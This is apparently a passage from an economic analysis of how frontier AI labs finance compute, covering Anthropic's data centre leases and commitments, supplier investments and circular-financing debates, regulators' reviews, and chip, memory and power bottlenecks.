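| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |

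River Bend and Meridian Arc borrowed over 50% more per megawatt than the other three. They may cost more to build, or their sponsors may have put in less of their own money.

Google supports the rent at all five sites, though the terms differ. At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf must finish the buildings, and Fluidstack starts paying rent as each one is ready. The lease lasts ten years, and Fluidstack can extend it twice by five years. If Fluidstack later stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a termination fee that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf.

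Google's backstop starts only when the lease does, so lenders rely on TeraWulf during construction. This may partly explain why Lake Mariner's debt pays 7.75 percent, two percentage points more than the A2 tranche of the chip financing. There is no comparable loan to Lake Mariner without Google's support, so the rate doesn't put a limit on what that support is worth.

If the TPU systems fill all 1.43 gigawatts at the five sites, the debt for chips and buildings totals about $35 billion per gigawatt. That is close to Epoch AI's figure for typical construction cost, $38 billion per gigawatt, so lenders would be paying nearly the full cost.

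Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Anthropic announced its $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion. The deals show that a lab can get far more compute than it could afford to buy. They are weaker evidence that investors will lend on a lab's promises alone, because all but $4.5 billion of the debt has some support from Broadcom or Google. Anthropic's annualised revenue had also passed $47 billion by the June announcement, so lenders had more revenue to rely on than when the plan was announced.

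### Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments

These leases are part of what Anthropic has promised to pay. The amended prospectus of November 2, 2026 listed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and related infrastructure. A purchase commitment is a contract to buy compute in future years, and the lab often has to pay even if it doesn't use the compute. The table divides the total by when Anthropic expects to incur the costs, using figures from Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The last two amounts and the yearly averages are calculated from those figures.

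| Period | Amount | Share of total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 – September 2027 | $69.8 billion | 8% | $70 billion |
| October 2027 – December 2030 | $377.7 billion | 42% | $116 billion |
| 2031 – 2045 | $447.9 billion | 50% | $30 billion |

The average falls after 2030 because many current contracts will have ended. Anthropic will probably sign new ones before then, so the fall doesn't mean that it plans to use less compute in the 2030s. Leases on buildings can last much longer than leases on chips. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, for example, mentions a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a TeraWulf site in Kentucky.

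About $213.8 billion of the total, or 24 percent, is conditional. Either someone can still end the agreement, or something has to happen before it takes effect, such as the supplier raising money, securing a site or getting regulatory approval. In the first year, $4.3 billion of the commitments are conditional and $65.5 billion are firmer. About a quarter of the commitments after the first year are conditional.

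Some of these conditions make Anthropic's supply of compute depend on credit markets. A developer can borrow because Anthropic has promised to pay rent, but in some contracts that promise takes effect only if the developer gets the loan. If lenders became cautious, Anthropic might owe less than $895.4 billion and also receive less compute.

The agreements with the three big cloud companies are firmer. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts the minimum payments at $276.2 billion: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes these sums even if it doesn't use the capacity, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver it. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the prospectus, explains that Anthropic must pay Google the difference if it spends less than the minimum.

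In that draft, about 80 percent of the $518 billion that Anthropic planned to spend with six partners was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. This included about $161.2 billion of Broadcom-related equipment leases, which neither side can cancel unless the other defaults. By October, the prospectus also covered Anthropic Direct, the company's programme for its own data centres. Forlini puts the rent under its five-year leases at $125.2 billion before interest. This may overlap with the Broadcom leases, so adding the two figures could count some payments twice.

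According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), an amendment of November 10 raised Anthropic's compute commitments further, to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within the first year and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic expects to pay another $150–175 billion under agreements without a fixed price, which would bring its planned spending to more than $1 trillion. The first year's bill is well below the $117.6 billion Anthropic raised from its listing, but whether it can pay later bills depends on its growth.

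### Ordering before demand is known

Labs have to order most of their compute long before they know how much they can sell. A lab that orders too little has to turn customers away or find more compute at short notice. Anthropic had this problem in the third quarter of 2026, when it used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, according to the prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That was just over half of its compute bill for the quarter.

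Anthropic says only that this compute costs "significantly more" than compute bought under multi-year deals. If it costs 50 percent more, ordering the same compute in advance would have saved about $1.7 billion. Even a 13 percent premium would account for the whole $567 million operating loss.

Some of the short-term compute may have come from SpaceX, whose contract with Anthropic is worth $3.75 billion a quarter at the full rate. The contract runs through May 2029, but either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Forlini reports that Anthropic's SpaceX deals could total $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic could cancel if demand falls, but SpaceX could also cancel to take back the chips for its own lab.

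Ordering too much compute is more dangerous for a lab than ordering too little. A lab that runs short loses sales and perhaps customers, but fixed payments that exceed its revenue could bankrupt it.

Retailers face a simpler version of this choice when they order stock for a season, and economists call it the newsvendor problem. Let u be the profit lost for each unit of demand that the lab can't serve, and o the loss on each unit of compute that it doesn't need. If the aim is to maximise average profit, the lab should order enough to cover demand with probability

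u / (u + o)

Suppose an H100-hour costs $2.60 to rent and brings in $8.70 of sales. Each hour of unmet demand loses the lab $6.10 of profit, and each unused hour wastes $2.60. The lab should order enough to meet demand in 70 percent of possible futures (6.10 ÷ 8.70). But if it can always rent more at short notice for 50 percent extra, a shortage costs only $1.30 an hour more, and it should order only enough to meet demand in 33 percent of them. A good short-term market therefore lets a lab order less in advance, although there may be little to rent when every lab is short at once.

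Dario Amodei has described a more cautious approach. According to EconoTimes, he said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still meet its obligations if demand is disappointing. If this means ordering only enough compute for that scenario, Anthropic should expect to run short nine times out of ten. In the simple formula, such a small order makes sense only if short-term compute costs about 11 percent more than compute ordered in advance, which is hard to reconcile with "significantly more".

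The risk of bankruptcy is a better explanation. The formula gives every lost dollar the same weight, but a loss that ends the company also destroys all its future profits. Amodei may also mean that Anthropic orders as much compute as it could still pay for in the bad scenario, which could be considerably more than it would need then. A lab that expects $2 of revenue for each dollar of compute can lose half of that revenue and still pay for its compute, though not its staff. Its researchers can also use any spare chips.

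OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote on X in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and that he considered having too little compute a bigger and more likely risk than having too much. Sarah Friar has also argued that more compute would already have brought OpenAI more revenue. OpenAI expects to spread the risk by sharing the cost of Stargate, its $500 billion infrastructure plan, with Oracle and the investors SoftBank and MGX.

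Anthropic's commitments now look less cautious than Amodei's description suggests. They average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, while its annualized third-quarter revenue was $68 billion. Anthropic could therefore pay these bills from sales in a 10th-percentile scenario only if its revenue still grew substantially.

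## Why do cloud companies and chipmakers finance their own customers?

A supplier that invests in a lab can gain from the lab's orders as well as from its stake in the lab. By the end of 2025, Microsoft had invested $11.7 billion of the $13 billion it had promised OpenAI, according to Game Industry Library (2026). In the year to June 2026 alone, Microsoft's annual filing shows $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, as reported in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). Microsoft doesn't disclose how much of that was profit.

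Such a company often has several roles at once. As a shareholder, it gains when the lab becomes more valuable. As a supplier, it sells compute to the lab, and as a reseller, it offers the lab's models to its own cloud customers. Google and Broadcom are also guarantors whose backstops help other companies borrow for Anthropic's data centres and chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with the labs by developing their own models.

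These roles can conflict. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) promoted a catalogue with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, and reported a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic shares. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also said that one of Microsoft's own small models matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost. He added that "every model is substitutable" in Microsoft's system, which is good for Microsoft but not for the labs it partly owns.

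### Microsoft and OpenAI

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) valued its roughly 27 percent stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft's Azure cloud. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had given it the first chance to supply any new compute OpenAI needed. Microsoft (2026) announced looser terms the following April.

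| Term | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Runs to 2032, exclusive until AGI | Runs to 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Developers' access to models only on Azure until AGI, other products on any cloud | Any cloud, though products normally reach Azure first |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until an expert panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
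| Microsoft's revenue share to OpenAI | Continues | Ends |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that rivals or exceeds human intelligence. Microsoft no longer has to judge whether OpenAI has reached AGI before working out what the two companies owe each other (Quartz, 2026). The April terms also gave OpenAI more room to sell through Microsoft's rivals. OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds by then, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026).

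OpenAI pays Microsoft both for Azure services and through a revenue share, which press reports put at 20 percent. According to leaked documents described in Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*, OpenAI's Azure inference bill was $3.8 billion in 2024 and $8.7 billion in the first nine months of 2025, while its revenue share payments were $494 million and $866 million. By these figures, Microsoft took in eight to ten times as much from inference as from the revenue share, but it had to run servers only for the inference.

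The leaked figures are hard to reconcile with other reported figures. If OpenAI paid Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, a payment of $866 million implies revenue of $4.3 billion in the first nine months of 2025. OpenAI's audited revenue for the whole year was reportedly $13.07 billion, so it would have had to earn $8.7 billion in the last quarter, far more than is consistent with its year-end run rate. Perhaps the leaked payment is net of what Microsoft owed OpenAI for Microsoft's own sales of OpenAI's models. The leaked inference bill for 2024 is also about twice Epoch AI's estimate.

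Microsoft's own filings give firmer figures. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI, including the revenue share. This was about 7 percent of Microsoft's total revenue. OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that year, equal to a quarter of the amount recorded. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the next quarter, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue and more than Xbox brought in.

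OpenAI's annualised revenue suggests sales of only $10–12 billion that quarter, barely more than the $10 billion Microsoft booked from it. A 20 percent revenue share would account for $2–2.4 billion of Microsoft's figure, and most of the rest presumably paid for compute.

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through notes that convert into non-voting shares, as Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's filings. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain, mostly on this stake. The gain was more than Amazon had invested, but it brought in no cash. Amazon also had an option to invest up to $5 billion more in later share sales.

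Anthropic can draw on Amazon's credit facility as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute, so the available credit rises along with Anthropic's compute bill. Before the listing, Amazon would have received convertible notes for each draw. It now receives common stock, so Anthropic can in effect pay for some of its compute with shares. The facility expires 30 months after the listing, around May 2029.

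Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic by early 2025, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The sums have since become much larger. Forlini lists up to $20 billion of potential financing from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

Anthropic's minimum payments are even larger, at $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. Amazon's $15 billion would cover about 14 percent of the minimum Anthropic owes it, and Google's $20 billion would cover about 16 percent. If the $30 billion that Google can tie to Anthropic's revenue comes on top of the $20 billion, Google's money could cover about 40 percent. Anthropic must get the rest from customers or other investors.

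Both cloud companies also want Anthropic to use their own chips, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. A cloud company pays Nvidia's profit margin on every Nvidia chip it buys. Designing its own chips is expensive, but a customer as large as Anthropic spreads that expense over many more of them. FTC staff found that the partnerships also included plans to develop chips together, so the cloud companies learn what a frontier lab needs from the next generation.

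### Nvidia and AMD

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI put ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems into service. The full investment would have been $10 billion a gigawatt, almost half of the $21 billion that Epoch AI estimates servers for a typical gigawatt cost. But the letter was not a contract, and Nvidia instead put $30 billion into OpenAI's February 2026 funding round.

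AMD, a much smaller seller of AI chips, offered its own shares to OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy six gigawatts of AMD's chips, and AMD granted it warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages, as it buys chips and as AMD's share price passes certain targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, the 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. The warrants work like a rebate on the chips, paid for by AMD's other shareholders, whose stakes in the company shrink. Those shareholders pay the full amount only if AMD's share price rises a great deal.

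### Following $10 billion through the accounts

Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of new shares in a lab, and the lab agrees to spend $10 billion on the company's cloud over four years. The cloud company spends $6 billion on servers and the electricity to run them. For simplicity, assume it pays all of this at the start and the servers are worthless after four years.

| Event | Cloud company's cash, in total | Revenue booked so far | Order book |
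|---|---|---|---|
| It buys the lab's shares | −$10 billion | 0 | 0 |
| The lab signs the contract | −$10 billion | 0 | $10 billion |
| It pays for servers and power | −$16 billion | 0 | $10 billion |
| The lab uses the cloud for one year | −$13.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| The lab completes the contract | −$6 billion | $10 billion | 0 |

The order book is the total of contracted sales that the company hasn't yet delivered. It rises by $10 billion when the lab signs and falls as the lab uses the servers and the company records revenue.

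After four years, the cloud company has reported $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of profit, and it holds shares that cost $10 billion. It has spent a net $6 billion, the cost of providing the computing, so in effect it has exchanged that computing for the shares. If the lab then fails, the company writes off $10 billion, but its loss over the whole period is $6 billion because it earlier made $4 billion in profit. FTC staff suggested that cloud companies may use spending requirements in this way to limit what they can lose on an investment.

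The servers do real work, but the table doesn't show whether anyone outside the arrangement pays for it. Suppose the lab's customers pay it $12 billion over the four years. The lab can then renew the contract out of its sales and have $2 billion left for other costs. If they pay only $3 billion, sales don't even cover the $6 billion cost of the servers and power, and the lab needs new investors to renew. The cloud company's revenue and order book are the same in both cases until the contract ends.

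### The charge of circular financing

Critics call such an arrangement circular financing, meaning that a supplier funds a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Their argument has four premises:

1. Suppliers give labs money in exchange for shares or debt.
2. The labs spend much of it on those suppliers' chips and cloud services.
3. The suppliers report this spending as revenue and orders, which makes them look more successful and helps them raise more money.
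4. Outside customers would not pay enough to support these purchases, so the sales will disappear when the financing stops.

The partnerships' terms support much of the first half of the argument. FTC staff found that the contracts required labs to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's own cloud, and called this "circular spending."

OpenAI's inference bill at Azure for 2024 and the first nine months of 2025 was $12.4 billion in the leaked documents, already more than Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019. Most of the $24.1 billion that Microsoft recorded the following year must therefore have come from OpenAI's customers and other investors, not from Microsoft's own investment.

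OpenAI made Microsoft's order book look much larger. At the end of September 2025, the order book stood at $392 billion (Microsoft, *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*), which did not yet include OpenAI's new $250 billion commitment (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). Three months later Microsoft reported $625 billion, an increase of $233 billion.

StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* summarizes Microsoft's January 2026 earnings call, where investors asked about OpenAI's 45 percent share of the contract backlog. Management replied that the other 55 percent had grown 28 percent in a year. Investors also asked about the length of the contracts, which averaged only about two and a half years, while Microsoft spread the cost of its servers over six. Management said most contracts for AI chips already covered the chips' useful lives. That is possible, since the average also includes ordinary software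 subscriptions, but outsiders can't check it contract by contract.

By June 2026, Microsoft's order book had grown 84 percent in a year, from $368 billion to $678 billion, but only 25 percent without OpenAI. Other customers' orders were therefore at most $460 billion, even if none of the earlier total was OpenAI's. That leaves at least $218 billion, almost a third of the book, for OpenAI. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* gives a nearly unchanged total of $677 billion for the end of September.

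Microsoft's wider business depends much less on the labs. Nearly 90 percent of its $214 billion of cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than frontier model companies. But OpenAI supplied about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to an analysis of its filings reported in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). Both figures can be true because most of what Microsoft sells through its cloud is still not AI.

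### Suppliers have always lent to buyers

Carmakers lend to people who buy cars, and aircraft makers help airlines finance planes. A supplier often knows its customers' business better than a bank does and can resell the goods if a customer stops paying. A loan lets a customer with good prospects and little cash buy earlier, and both companies benefit if the customer succeeds.

*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper on competition, accepts that supplier financing can serve legitimate purposes but compares the AI deals with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. During that boom, equipment makers lent billions to telephone and internet companies, which bought equipment they would not otherwise have ordered. When those companies failed, the loans became bad debts, and it became clear that the sales had overstated demand.

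The telecoms suppliers delivered equipment that worked, but the loans went bad because too few people paid to use the networks. The soundness of AI financing likewise depends on whether final customers pay enough to cover the cost. The table applies this test to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's figures come from leaked audited accounts, and Anthropic's come from press reports for 2025 and its prospectus for 2026.

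| Lab and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share of costs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34.0 billion | 38% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $9.7 billion | 46% |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $34.5 billion | 96% |

About 9 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue came from two of its investors, $867 million from SoftBank and $303 million from Microsoft. Without that revenue, the share falls to 35 percent. Anthropic's partners also use its models, but their payments are not public, so its 96 percent may also include some circular revenue.

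Anthropic comes close to passing the test for 2026, but not yet for the roughly $900 billion of compute it has promised to buy. OpenAI clearly failed it in 2025. It probably still fails, because its sales in the third quarter of 2026 were about equal to the revenue Microsoft alone booked from it, and it also rents from Oracle, CoreWeave and others. So the fourth premise is partly right for OpenAI's suppliers. Some of their sales depend on investors' money, but most of that money comes from investors other than the suppliers.

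A fast-growing lab pays for its next models before they earn anything, so it can fail the test for a year or two and still be sound. Passing can also make a lab look sounder than it is, because some of its customers are start-ups that pay for AI with venture capital, and their payments are only as reliable as their funding.

The cost of compute also depends on how long chips last. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* argues that AI chips have a useful life of one to three years, while cloud companies spread their cost over five or six years. In the example above, $6 billion of servers would cost $1 billion a year over six years but $3 billion a year over two. The consultancy Bain estimates that AI companies' annual revenue in 2030 will be $800 billion less than they need. Assuming the shorter chip life, the paper raises that shortfall to more than $1.5 trillion.

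That correction looks too large, because chip rental prices had risen by May 2026, when the H100 was roughly four years old, and nobody would pay more to rent obsolete chips. The paper also treats a plateau in model capabilities as likely, which was a poor forecast.

### What a lab gets, and what it gives up

A partner can give a lab compute before the lab could afford to buy any, and at a lower price. According to FTC staff's account of internal documents, an employee of one cloud company complained that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips, and wrote that steep discounts encouraged them to hoard. This gave those customers an advantage, and smaller developers presumably had to wait.

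Guarantees such as Broadcom's also make borrowing cheaper for a lab, and cloud partners bring it customers. Microsoft has about 100,000 customers on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and a company that already buys from Microsoft can add a lab's models without approving a new supplier.

In return, the lab becomes dependent on its partner. Microsoft received about $17 billion from OpenAI in 2025, which was about half of OpenAI's total costs and included 81 percent of its cost of revenue. If Microsoft had raised its prices by 10 percent, OpenAI would have owed another $1.7 billion, or 13 percent of its revenue that year. Long contracts prevent sudden increases like that, but the lab still has to renegotiate when they end.

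The revenue share is a further cost that grows with sales whether or not the lab makes a profit. At an annualised revenue of $50 billion, a 20 percent share is $10 billion a year. The cap agreed in April 2026 limits the total payments, but the announcement doesn't include its size.

Chips create a more technical kind of lock-in, because software tuned for one type can run slowly or not at all on another. FTC staff warned that moving between specialised AI chips and clouds could take a long time. Anthropic invested for years in software that lets it use several types of chip, which makes it harder for any one supplier to lock it in. A lab that stays with one type avoids that expense but has less bargaining power later.

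Partners also learn a lot about the lab. One cloud company described this information as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". It helps the company decide what to build and may also help it compete. According to another internal document, the company would learn to refine models faster by working with a lab than by waiting for its own models to mature.

### What regulators have done

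In January 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet to hand over information, and its staff published their findings a year later. The findings covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had reportedly invested a total of about $24 billion in the three partnerships.

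FTC staff saw a risk that cloud companies might restrict other developers' access to chips and skilled engineers, that labs might find it too costly to change suppliers, and that partners might use confidential information to build competing products. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, put it more strongly in the agency's press release, warning that the partnerships could create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. But the report did not find that any company had broken the law, and staff did not attempt a full economic analysis.

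Ferguson (2025) disagreed with part of the report in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which his fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined. Ferguson became the agency's chair three days later. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs expected the new leadership to examine large technology companies' AI deals more closely, but another firm, Troutman, still considered the report's significance uncertain that August in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025).

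Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. It had closed its inquiries into Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic the previous autumn.

The partnerships have changed more through negotiation than through regulation. OpenAI won the right to sell on any cloud because its contract with Microsoft no longer suited it, and Anthropic now buys from at least four large suppliers. Both labs are freer to choose their cloud partners than they were when the FTC began its study, but they now owe their suppliers far more. The $250 billion that OpenAI committed to spend on Azure in October 2025 is about ten times what the cloud companies had invested in all three partnerships when the FTC's report came out.

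## When do chips, memory and power set the limit instead of money?

A lab with plenty of money can still run short of compute, because factories, power lines and data centres take much longer to build than a loan takes to arrange. A firm's binding constraint is the input whose shortage currently limits its growth. Another billion dollars brings more compute fairly soon if that input is money, but if it is chips or electricity, the extra spending mostly raises prices until new factories or power lines are ready.

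### Months to make a chip, years to build a factory

An AI chip combines logic, which does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds it data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the two. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all the logic and does most of the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that chip production grows only as fast as the slowest of the three steps: making logic, making memory and packaging them together.

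When the factories have room, a buyer could have working compute five to seven months after placing an order. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes a chip's logic about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. The cloud company CoreWeave then needed about three months to install its chips in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year.

When chip factories are full, buyers have to wait for a new one to be built, which takes two to four years and sometimes longer, according to the Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). Most of the delay comes from building clean rooms, which are needed because a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. TSMC has run its 3-nanometre production lines near or above their planned capacity since late 2025, partly by putting off maintenance. Customers have booked its 2-nanometre capacity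 through 2028, and booked all the capacity of its fourth Arizona factory before construction began.

Getting electricity can take just as long. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide, including wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, are waiting for a grid connection, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Gas turbines, transformers and new transmission lines are also bottlenecks that take years to clear, according to Kauf (2026) in the IEA presentation *Key questions on energy and AI*.

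Some American developers hope to avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site. But turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025, so these developers may have to wait for turbines instead. To keep the supply reliable, they also need 30 to 70 percent more generating equipment than the data centre's demand alone would require, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. By early 2026, about a fifth of the on-site gas projects had started clearing land or building.

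### Packaging ran short first, then memory

Packaging was the main shortage in chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Memory became the bottleneck during 2025. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and the IEA expects at least that long, while SK Hynix's chief executive has said it could continue until 2030.

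AI chip designers can get more advanced logic by outbidding phone makers, but to get more packaging or high-bandwidth memory (HBM), they mostly have to outbid other AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12 percent of the world's supply of advanced logic, but over 90 percent of the supply of packaging and of HBM.

Demand for memory also rises faster than the number of chips because newer chips carry more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), about twice as much as its older H200. HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves much less memory for phones and laptops. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 percent of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19 to 15 percent.

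CNAS finds that power was the most common limit on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, and that chips replaced it in 2026. Epoch AI gives a different order, but the two accounts are compatible because Epoch AI compares the parts of a chip with one another and leaves power out. Companies also faced different limits at the same time. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI's executives said a few months later that their limit had moved from power to chips.

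Logic will probably be the next constraint. It limited production less in 2024 and 2025, but Nvidia's new Rubin chips use the same 3-nanometre process as many other products, and CNAS already counts logic among the scarcest inputs. If the four designers doubled their use of advanced wafers every year and total output stayed the same, their share would rise from 12 percent in 2025 to 48 percent in 2027 and 96 percent in 2028. TSMC is adding capacity, so the actual shares should be lower, but the designers can't keep growing for much longer by outbidding phone makers.

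Manufacturers could have expanded earlier. TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already started the AI boom. CNAS attributes this to bad experiences with earlier swings in demand. During the chip shortage that followed the pandemic, customers placed duplicate orders to secure enough supply, and chipmakers that mistook those orders for real demand built too much. Memory had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, but repeated booms and busts have left three main ones. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real.

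TSMC planned to invest up to $56 billion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. That is about 8 percent of the almost $700 billion that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to spend that year, mostly on AI infrastructure.

### What extra money does when supply is fixed

Suppose the world has a fixed supply of 100 units of compute, and buyers spend $100 on it. One lab spends $20 and gets 20 units. If it doubles its spending to $40 and everyone else still spends $80, the price rises to $1.20 a unit. The lab now gets about 33 units, and the other buyers get about 67 instead of 80. But if every buyer doubles its spending, the price doubles to $2 a unit and each buyer gets the same amount of compute as before.

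Long contracts make prices jump further. If contracts have already fixed the price and the user of 80 of those units, the lab can spend its extra $20 only on the remaining 20, so their price doubles.

Rental prices in 2026 fit this description. They had risen about 30 percent by May. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports that Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its prices on October 1 for customers without long contracts. The last column gives later market prices from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). These "implied" prices aren't directly comparable with a single company's price list.

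| Nvidia chip | Nebius until September 30 | Nebius from October 1 | Increase | Implied price, November 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 an hour | $4.50 | 17% | – |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 20% | – |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 19% | $9.52 |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 21% | $10.85 |

The B300 price fell 5.7 percent in the week to November 28, while the other three rose. A one-week fall in one chip's price is weak evidence that the shortage is easing.

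Advertised prices overstate what most customers pay. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Even the lower figure is 37 percent above the $2 that Epoch AI treats as typical for 2024. If rents had fallen in line with the usual 30 percent yearly improvement in chips' cost-effectiveness, an hour would have cost about $1.20 by then, less than half the transaction price.

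Higher prices also shift components between industries. The price of some types of ordinary memory rose by more than 600 percent in 2025, and analysts expected the shortage to shrink the smartphone market by 13 percent and the PC market by 11 percent in 2026. But suppliers don't always sell to the highest bidder. TSMC keeps some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, because it trusts their demand to last.

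A shortage can slow growth without stopping it. Analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of limited packaging capacity. But Epoch AI found that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of those chips in the third quarter, 65 percent more than in the second. Because the newer chips were faster, the computing power it shipped doubled.

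Demand for inference may still outrun supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled the output of Nvidia's latest chips, about 40 percent of the world's computing power, running a large open model at the end of 2025. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second for fairly short requests, but only 500 million for the very long ones that coding agents often make. Demand was somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand would catch up in about a year and a half even if supply started out five times as large.

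These figures are rough, and newer ones show supply growing faster. Capacity for serving agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, because memory and software improved as well as raw speed. That is still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

### Two labs' share of the world's compute

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. They can outgrow the rest of the world for as long as they can take a larger share. If they start with 20 percent, and each year their compute grows by a factor of a and the world's by a factor of w, then after t years

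share = 20% × (a ÷ w)ᵗ

In Epoch AI's example, which assumes fourfold and threefold annual growth, the share rises by a third each year, reaching 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five.

The world's computing capacity now seems to be growing more slowly than in that example. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate, because recent chips will make up most of it. Epoch AI's November figure for the growth of total capacity over the past year is already close, at 2.6-fold.

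The labs may also be growing more slowly. Fourfold growth in compute spending at Anthropic and threefold growth at OpenAI combine to about 3.4-fold growth. In the last two rows of the table, compute grows at the same rate as spending, on the assumption that higher rents cancel out the improvement in chips.

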